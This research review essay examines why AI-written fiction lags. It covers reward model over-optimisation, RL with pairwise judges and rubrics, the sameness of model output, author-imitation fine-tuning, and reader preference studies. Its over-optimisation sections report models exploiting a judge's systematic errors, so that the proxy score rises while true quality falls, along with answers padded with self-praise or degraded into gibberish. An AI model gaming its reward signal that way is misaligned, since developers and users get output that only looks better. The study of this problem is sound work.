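Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models. They then trained GPT-3 models against the smaller ones and tracked the score from the large one, which they treated as true quality. It rose and then fell, following this curve:

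true quality = d × (a − b ln d)

Quality is measured relative to the starting model, and d is how far training has moved the model, measured as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each text that the trained model writes is some number of times more probable under that model than under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios. The constants a and b depend on the judge.

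With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve runs as follows:

| Distance d | True quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 (back to the starting level) |
| 10 | −1.51 |

A developer would get the best model by stopping at 2.7, and training past 7.4 would make the model worse than the original. The developer couldn't rely on the judge's score to detect the decline, since that score can keep rising throughout. A better judge would allow much more training before the decline began. If b were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the peak would move from 2.7 to about 20.

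Ordinary random noise in the judge's scores would not explain the fall, because true quality would still rise, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of an unusual kind or something else was at work. One possibility is that the judge makes systematic mistakes, which the model can learn to exploit during training.

Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

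A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), finds that the curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4 in place of human readers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They find that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

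√(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, which is d² in Gao's notation. Once K passes roughly ln M, further training brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. More comparisons help, but slowly. Going from 1,000 to 1 million doubles ln M, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, although a 70-billion-parameter reward model was again used in place of people.

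These experiments did not focus on fiction, but Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, saw a similar pattern in short stories. They trained several models, each on one criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion improved steadily, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

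### Rewarding the better of two texts

One way to delay over-optimisation is to judge texts in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Writing-Zero* with Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter base model, mainly on writing in Chinese. Their judge, built from the same base model, reads two texts, sets out principles for the task, criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10.

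For each request, the writing model produces a group of answers. The training program picks one at random as the reference. Every answer that the judge scores above the reference earns +1, and the others earn −1. As the model improves, the reference improves too, so the model can't keep earning rewards by repeating what worked before.

Jia and colleagues compared the result with a model trained against a conventional reward model:

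| Model | WritingBench (out of 10) | In-house writing test | Share of the answer spent explaining its own merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 | not reported |
| Trained on separate scores | 8.87 | 2.83 | 22% |
| Trained on comparisons | 8.29 | 3.84 | 4% |

The model trained on separate scores scored highest on WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by a model. Yet some of its answers had turned into gibberish during training. A reward model also graded the in-house test, but Jia and colleagues report that its scores closely follow human ratings.

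The conventional reward model actually predicted human choices better. On existing examples of cultural and creative writing, it picked the preferred text 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the judge that made comparisons. So a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts doesn't reliably show how well it will work in training, which can produce texts unlike any in the set. But the two runs also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not account for the whole difference in results.

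Li and colleagues better isolated the judge's effect. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue a story from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far, and they borrowed the random reference from Writing-Zero. They also trained a version with the same method but a conventional reward model in place of their judge. People preferred the stories from the model trained with the judge 62.7% of the time.

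### Rubrics as rewards

A judge that gives only an overall verdict doesn't specify what makes writing good. A rubric lists separate criteria, such as whether the dialogue is believable or the ending follows from the plot. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers began using rubrics for training as well as evaluation, as they looked for a counterpart to RLVR for tasks without an automatic check.

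When a judgement is split into parts, some parts can still be unreliable. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Gemini 3 Flash assess 100 chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label for factual accuracy in 87% of cases, but for four graded qualities, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly in only 38–58%. Exact matches are harder on graded scales, and the model was usually within one step, but it also tended to be too generous. The order of the texts can also affect a model's judgement. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first of two texts about 60% of the time.

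In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) made a separate rubric for each request. Qwen3-32B first listed 15 to 20 qualities that the text might need, merged them into five to eight, and described what each level of performance would look like. It also wrote example answers and scored the attempts of the two models being trained, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

Unusually, the writing model also receives the rubric before it starts. When a user sends a new request, another small model writes a rubric and adds it to the prompt. This turns a one-sentence request into a detailed brief, which many users would otherwise have to write themselves.

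Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B's score on WritingBench, here on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in three stages:

| Stage | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.681 | |
| After imitating example answers, without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.044 |
| After imitating example answers, with rubrics | 0.816 | 0.091 |
| After reinforcement learning against the rubrics | 0.863 | 0.047 |

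The first two stages are alternatives that both start from the original model, and the last continues from the version with rubrics. Rubric quality mattered a lot. When Qwen3-32B wrote each rubric in one step, without the listing and merging, the imitation stage reached only 0.719, slightly worse than with no rubric.

Rubrics also helped models that had no extra training. On WritingBench, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it revised its answers using the small model's rubrics. Better instructions alone produced this gain, but Jia and colleagues' gibberish-prone model had also done well on WritingBench. The benchmark includes fields such as law and finance, so the score is not a measure of fiction.

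Motwani and colleagues used a rubric of 13 criteria for short fiction but introduced them one at a time. Their writer was Qwen3-4B, and the judge was a frozen copy of the same model. For each prompt:

1. The model writes eight stories.
2. The judge compares every pair on each criterion introduced so far.
3. Each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, with the newest criterion carrying half the weight and the older ones sharing the rest.
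4. After 100 training steps, a new criterion enters the rubric.

When the fifth criterion is added, for example, it counts for half and the first four count for an eighth each. The method moves on to the next criterion at about the point where training on a single criterion had begun to damage the stories.

A model can learn from a copy of itself because recognising a better story can be easier than writing one. To test this, Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models write several stories and pick the best. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, judged the chosen stories better than ordinary first attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the Qwen3 model.

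A comparison method that scored stories against the whole rubric at once stopped improving after a few hundred steps. Its wins against the original model, as judged by GPT-5.2, levelled off at around 55–65%. Rubric Curriculum RL kept improving past 1,000 steps and reached roughly 75%. Removing one component at a time shows what contributed to this:

| Method | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
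| Separate scores, whole rubric at once | 57.5% |
| Separate scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons, whole rubric at once | 69.6% |
| Pairwise comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% |

For fiction, comparing the stories mattered much more than adding the criteria gradually. For health questions, adding criteria gradually produced most of the gain, and replacing comparisons with separate scores reduced the gain only slightly. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment, are easier to verify. A judge can score that answer on its own, but "a clear plot structure" is easier to judge by comparing one story with another.

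People still have to write the rubric, and the method takes much more work than running a test. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so using all 13 criteria requires the judge to make at least 364 comparisons for every prompt.

### What people thought of the results

If one model judges another, the two may share a taste that readers don't have. The risk is especially clear in Writer-R1, where a Qwen model wrote the rubrics and the examples, scored the attempts, and trained another Qwen model, which a judge built on Qwen then evaluated. Human readers are therefore the more important test. All four research groups used them, and in each case people preferred the trained model to the model it started from:

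| Study | Model trained | Judge in training | Human judges | Result against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Writing-R1, a sister model to Writing-Zero | 32-billion-parameter model | evaluators, 166 cases | better 28%, equal 64%, worse 8% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen, 72 billion | 32-billion-parameter model | annotators, 300 prompts | better 72.4%, equal 10.1%, worse 17.5% |
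| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3-32B | four experts | average score rose from 0.592 to 0.741 |
| Motwani and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | frozen copy of itself | three professional annotators, 500 pairs each | preferred 70.5% of the time |

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve writing without an automatic check. It is weaker evidence about how far writing can improve, because every starting model was much less capable than today's best. Only Li and colleagues had people compare their model's output with that of a leading commercial model. Their model's stories beat those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, in 59.1% of cases and lost in 25.4%, on the kind of task their model was trained for.

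The human results are also less complete than the automatic ones. In Jia and colleagues' study, people judged only Writing-R1, which had prior training on example answers, and not Writing-Zero, which learned from comparisons alone. The Writing-R1 trained on comparisons won 28 cases, lost 18 and tied 120 against a version trained on separate scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

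In Motwani and colleagues' study, model judges and people both favored the trained model over the original, but the model judges disagreed about the size of the improvement. On a second fiction benchmark, the trained model won 69.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2 and 59.2% of those judged by Claude Opus 4.5. When Claude scored the stories against a rubric instead of comparing them, the average fell slightly after training, from 40.8 to 40.0 out of 100. The human annotators were unanimous on only 70.8% of pairs.

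### A word game as a stand-in for creativity

Another approach trains a model on a checkable task that seems to require creativity, which avoids the need to judge prose. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) uses Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to some of the words on a board but not others. For instance, the clue "platform" might link "chair", "altar" and "stage".

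They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to give clues and to guess. When a model gave a clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the partner, and the reward was:

share of target words guessed − share of other words guessed − share of guesses that were not on the board

If the partner finds two of three targets and also picks one of four other words, the reward is 2/3 − 1/4 ≈ 0.42. Nobody has to decide whether the clue is clever. But the reward depends on Gemini's associations, so a clue that would work for a human partner could fail.

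After 230 training steps on simplified boards, the researchers tested the models on ten creativity benchmarks and four reasoning benchmarks. Some of the results, before and after training, were:

| Test | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of five-sentence stories | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| Creativity of 1,000-word stories, out of 100 | 31.4 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 39.6 | 48.2 → 48.8 |
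| Connections puzzles fully solved, per cent | 11.5 → 11.7 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 50.8 → 47.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), per cent | 43.3 → 56.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 80.0 → 66.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), per cent | 41.4 → 47.0 | 52.5 → 54.5 | 61.1 → 59.1 |

The largest model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, including interpreting metaphors and explaining jokes, but most of the gains were small. It got worse at Connections, a newspaper word-grouping puzzle that closely resembles the training game. Deshpande and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, because the original and trained versions performed almost equally when they answered without extended reasoning.

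The smaller models mainly improved at reasoning instead. But on AIME, the 13-point changes in the first and last columns are only four problems each. Deshpande and colleagues didn't train a model on a different game for comparison, so the gains may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from practice at linking distant ideas.

Claude Opus 4.7, not human readers, scored the stories for creativity. The experiment therefore removed the subjective judge from training but still needed one to test whether the training had worked. Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose by 0.6 points out of 100 on the longer stories.

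## How far prompts change a model's default prose

Training on people's preferences can improve a model's stories, but it also tends to make them more alike. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three results they print, a woman named Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam is left behind.

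A user who doesn't mention plot or style gets the model's default. No failed test will push the model away from that default, so the user can only try to change it through prompting.

### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this sameness across more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. On their scale, answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

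When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success.

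In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures overstate the effect, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and usually a length even when their ideas differ. Using Jiang and colleagues' own data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, similarity exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

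Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. They did the same with answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models:

| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 open models |
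|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. Among the newer models' answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

We can't tell from this whether models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions came from language models. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

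Evidence about recurring style is more anecdotal. A post on slhck.info (2026) describes a revision by Claude that opened with a table of changes, then refuted claims the document had never explained, using phrases such as "the single most important correction". *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a habit of treating abstract ideas as characters that act on one another. Both writers chose examples because they found them irritating, so the posts don't show how common these habits are.

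### Why preference training narrows the output

Zhang and colleagues propose that people's own preferences cause part of the narrowing. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If the people who compare answers for a reward model share this tendency, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, the reward model will learn it too. They write the reward as:

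reward = true quality + α × ln(probability under the base model) + noise

The probability that the base model gives an answer measures how typical that answer is. The constant α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good stories gets the higher reward.

If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to:

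(probability under the base model) × e^(reward ÷ β)

Substituting the biased reward turns this into:

(probability under the base model)^γ × e^(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several stories are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and only γ matters. Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good plots. With the invented value α = 0.6, training changes their probabilities as follows:

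| Plot | Base model | After training, β = 0.3 (γ = 3) | After training, β = 0.1 (γ = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner disappears | 50% | 78% | 97% |
| Friend moves abroad | 30% | 17% | 3% |
| Last star goes out | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |

The star story is as good as the others, but it almost vanishes. A better reward model would not prevent this, because it would only predict the biased preferences more accurately.

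Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using a dataset in which people had rated chatbot answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs where both answers had the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of a preference for typical answers, but those answers might also have been better in ways other than correctness, such as clarity. The ratings also measured helpfulness in general, not the quality of fiction.

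The bias also can't explain all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu, an open model, as 100% minus the poems' average similarity. The base model scored 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after the model learned to imitate example answers and to 10.8% after preference training. More variety disappeared during imitation, though preference training removed about half of what was left.

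Narrowing can be useful when one answer is better than the others. A user who asks for a sorting function loses little if the model always writes the same good one. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* compares code with book reviews. Narrower output meant that models produced efficient programs more often, but expressed fewer opinions in other areas.

### Prompts that ask for variety

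Users and developers can try to change a model's default prose by rewording the request, adding examples of the style they want, or training the model further. The evidence for rewording is mostly about variety, while further training has the best evidence of improving prose, as judged by expert readers.

With Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for five stories instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability. The user can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The reasoning is that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response to any request. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one familiar joke, but a typical response to a request for several jokes with their probabilities has to contain a range of jokes. For "Without a goodbye", this method produced stories about an emailed farewell from a friend,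 the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. Larger models gained more. On the Tulu poems, a direct request kept 23.8% of the base model's variety after preference training, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. The trained model could therefore still produce much of the variety that was missing from its direct answers.

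People noticed the difference as well. Thirty people for each type of writing rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One text per request | Five per request | Five, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for five at once. For stories, it came from asking for probabilities.

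The human raters judged only how different the texts were, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality of the texts. The basic method lowered the quality scores slightly, though less in larger models. Versions that asked the model to plan first, or to continue over several rounds, avoided the drop and sometimes raised the scores in the larger models.

Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. On a set of simple questions with many right answers, up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when it was also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. These questions were much simpler than a request for a story, where the human ratings favoured asking for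 probabilities.

Changing the wording can also help when the user wants a single answer. Schaeffer and colleagues chose five alternative wordings of their metaphor request in advance and tried them on 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All five usually increased the variety measured from the embeddings, and the poet wording more than tripled one such measure.

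The effect on ideas was smaller. Among answers the researchers could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34–35% under the strongest wordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers they couldn't classify also roughly doubled, which makes the comparison less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the new metaphors were better.

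Changing how the software picks words seems less promising. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a setting meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase variety, since they found no such benefit in the human evaluations run by its inventors. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that common ways of picking words suit questions with correct answers, and proposes a replacement. Users also can't always change these settings. In its guide to GPT-6.2, OpenAI tells developers to leave out temperature, the usual control for randomness, because the model does not support it.

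More variety doesn't help much if every draft has the same weakness, such as clichéd prose.

### Imitating an author, with and without further training

A user who dislikes the default style can show the model examples of a better one. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control tone. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this advice and its limits most thoroughly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They asked models and trained writers to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

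The human writers were 28 students and graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers:

- 20 excerpts from the author's work;
- a description of the author's style, written with the help of five doctoral students in English literature;
- a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage, which could be up to 450 words long.

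Few users would ever write such a careful prompt.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on chosen examples) separately for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, split them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each excerpt. They then trained the model to write the original excerpt from its description, keeping the passages used in the test out of the training data.

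The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the results without knowing which passages came from a model. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage over the human one:

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
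| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The figures for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make differences look larger than percentages do. The paper divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so if readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is (p ÷ (1 − p))². For experts' judgements of quality, the ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87, which means they went from choosing the AI passage 27% of the time to 58%.

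Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict and removed many of the signs of machine writing. The detection program Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés statistically accounted for about 16% of the link between detectability and experts' dislike of the prompted passages, but almost none of it after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned passages copied little exact wording from the authors' originals.

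Fine-tuning GPT-4o produced better writing than this elaborate prompt did, but we can't tell how much of that ability the model already had. It was fine-tuned on each author's complete works, while the prompt contained only 20 excerpts. Results were no better for authors with more text, which suggests that a modest amount was enough, but the model may still have learned something new.

The comparison between the columns is also imperfect, because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 20 more authors than the fine-tuned ones. For the 30 authors with both prompted and fine-tuned passages, Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated how much more often both groups of readers chose the AI passage after fine-tuning. The median increase was 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. The quality figure rose for 24 of the 30 authors.

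The researchers tested only one kind of prompt, on models from 2024, and did not ask the models to write several versions or revise. A newer model might get closer to the fine-tuned result with a prompt alone, but this experiment didn't test that.

Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, which a publisher could easily afford, but someone using a chat window usually can't fine-tune the model. Developers can also change how they train the model that every user gets. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) present changes to training as a way to restore variety.

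### What companies still ask users to specify

AI companies still publish style instructions for their newest models. These mostly concern reports, messages and other working prose, not fiction.

OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct by default than earlier models, and tells developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise". It suggests new instructions telling the model to use the same terms as the user and the sources, write in the active voice, and avoid references that make sense only later in the answer. It also suggests telling the model to consider what readers don't know when it drafts something for other people.

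On long tasks, a model can carry shorthand from its private reasoning into the final answer, so OpenAI also suggests telling it to write that answer anew for someone who has seen none of the earlier work. The writer at slhck.info suspected a similar cause for Claude's odd revisions, which read as if Claude's reasoning had ended up in the document.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says the model uses few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon, but that its prose can be denser than its predecessor's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. To correct this, Anthropic supplies a paragraph that defines "mannered prose" as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement, such as "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying". The paragraph explains why such phrases annoy readers and tells the model to use a literal phrase whenever one is available. Anthropic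 says the single sentence "Please remove all mannered prose" also tends to work.

The short version suggests that the model can already recognise and avoid this style, and that the user only needs to name it. If so, the prompt works much as "work step by step" once did in mathematics. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes readers' ratings with and without its instructions, so the guides are evidence that the defaults still need correcting, but don't show how well the corrections work.

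Style instructions can also go out of date. Earlier Claude models overused bullet points and bold text, so many developers wrote rules against formatting. Claude Fable 5.1 tends to use too little formatting, and Anthropic now advises removing those rules or replacing them with a description of when formatting is appropriate.

Some style instructions express a preference rather than correct a fault, as do instructions about typefaces and project conventions. A novelist may want metaphor and flourish that would be out of place in a safety manual.

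### When readers prefer the AI version

General readers often like AI prose at least as much as human prose, even without fine-tuning or a clever prompt. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, general readers judged the prompted AI passages better written 57% of the time. The researchers also cite a blind New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI versions.

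The quiz is weaker evidence than its size suggests. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post by a reader who took it, points out that Claude had chosen the human passages, not all of them were especially good, and many readers of American poetry would recognise one. The quiz had only five pairs, so most of what it showed applies to those passages rather than to writing in general.

Researchers at Villanova University ran a more controlled test with 1,682 readers, using three stories by human authors and three versions that an AI model had generated from them (*国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, 2026). Readers found the AI stories more engaging (*We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging*, Time, 2026) and could not tell whether stories were AI-generated (*People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, dpa, 2026). They rated the AI stories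 as better and more absorbing, especially when the stories were wrongly credited to a person (Darth Sahara, *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, on a Russian technology site, 2026). Readers' beliefs about the author therefore affect their ratings, so a blind test may overstate how much they would like a story labelled as AI-written.

In all three tests, the model started with somebody else's material. Claude wrote its own versions of existing passages for the quiz, the Villanova stories came from human originals, and Chakrabarty and colleagues told the models in detail what should happen. The tests therefore measure how well a model writes a scene more than how well it invents one. The similar plots in the "Without a goodbye" stories appeared when the model had to invent nearly everything. A user who supplies the events and characters may avoid much of that similarity,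 although none of these tests compared prompts with and without a plot.

All of these results also predate GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they may understate what current models can do.

The gap between expert and general readers is harder to explain by the choice of passages, because both groups in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study judged the same ones. Experts chose the prompted models' passages for quality 27% of the time, and general readers 57% of the time. Experts were less likely to choose passages that were easier to detect as AI-written, but general readers were not.

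Experts also agreed with one another more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. So general readers slightly preferred AI on average, but their individual choices had little in common.

This disagreement affects training as well as testing. If the people who supply preference data judge more like general readers than like experts, training will reward the prose that experts dislike while appearing to succeed by its own measure. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each of a large set of answers and found that reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A user whose taste differs from the average therefore has more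 reason to describe it in the prompt.

Blind tests that compare one AI passage with one human passage also can't show how similar AI passages are to each other. Someone who reads one AI story about Elara's disappearance may reasonably prefer it to a human story, but a magazine editor who receives 50 of them in a week would notice the repetition.

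## Other explanations for the gap: priorities, data and standards of judgement

The weaknesses of AI fiction may have causes other than the lack of an automatic check. Developers may have put less work into writing, or given models less useful training for it. Readers may also hold fiction to a standard that makes steady progress hard to see.

### Priorities: what happened to writing in GPT-5.2

At a meeting with developers in January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had limited bandwidth and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better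 than GPT-4.5.

The lack of an automatic check for stories doesn't easily explain a decline in writing quality, because stories were no easier to check in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and promoted it partly as a writing aid. Neglect explains the decline better, although heavy training on other tasks might also have damaged the prose. If neglect was the whole cause, writing should have recovered once OpenAI worked on it again, even without an automatic check.

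OpenAI reported a recovery within weeks. Its March announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), describes the update to ChatGPT's most-used model as a stronger writing partner. The evidence is two poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last round. GPT-5.2 Instant's poem ends by explaining that his hands tremble from "the tenderness of leaving". The newer poem lists what he has carried, including court summonses and postcards of beaches he never saw, and ends with the lid of a mailbox closing, followed by a mailbox emoji. Many readers would probably prefer the newer poem, but OpenAI chose both, gave no reader ratings, and did not compare the new model with GPT-4.5. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) again led with code, research, data analysis and office documents.

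The leaderboard NC-Bench's *AI-isms* gives scores for some of these models, in per cent:

| Model | Creative writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.87 | 91.93 |
| GPT-5.4, standard setting | 90.94 | 84.32 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 91.17 | 93.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, standard setting | 88.10 | 82.43 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 88.66 | 90.65 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning, the creative writing score rose by 4.3 points and the overall score by 1.3, as we would expect if OpenAI had paid more attention to writing. But turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's overall score by 8.9 points and its writing score by only 0.2. This fits the checkability explanation, because developers train reasoning largely on checkable tasks. The writing scores also had less room to rise, and we can't tell from two models whether quality dipped in between.

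Research outside the big companies gives better evidence that models' creative writing improves when people work on it. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on one author's books reversed expert readers' verdict on its prose, and four research groups improved models' stories by training them against model judges. None of these researchers had an automatic check for good writing.

How easily results can be checked may still influence what developers choose to work on. Tests give quicker and cheaper feedback on code, which could by itself lead a company with limited bandwidth to favour coding. Altman didn't give this as a reason, but if it played a part, writing was neglected partly because it has no equivalent tests.

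### Data and money: Karpathy's further factors

Karpathy's post of November 2025 concentrated on whether a system can practise a task and receive an automatic reward. In April 2026 he gave a talk that added other factors, and Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, published an AI-written summary with an edited transcript. The summary contains what it calls a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

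In the transcript, Karpathy describes the pattern more simply, as some combination of "verifiable" plus "labs care".

If the factors multiply, extra attention achieves less on a task that is hard to check. If code had a verifiability of 0.9 and fiction 0.3 (invented figures), the same increase in attention would help code three times as much, other things being equal. If the factors add, it would help both equally. Nobody has measured the factors, so we can't tell from the formula which is right. The formula may also count one cause twice, because companies give more attention to skills that customers will pay for.

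Chess is Karpathy's main example of a checkable skill that lagged until somebody worked on it. A program can easily check whether a move is legal and who has won, and specialised chess programs beat the best human players decades before GPT-4. Yet OpenAI's language models became much better at chess only between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy attributes this improvement to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to the pretraining set, although some people took it as a sign of general progress. This is his understanding rather than the result of a controlled comparison, but if he is right, being easy to check was not enough to make the models good at chess.

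Another of his examples is less clear. Language models failed to count the letters in "strawberry" until developers fixed the problem, even though one line of code can check the answer. Neglect may have played a part, but models also process text as word fragments, which makes individual letters harder to identify.

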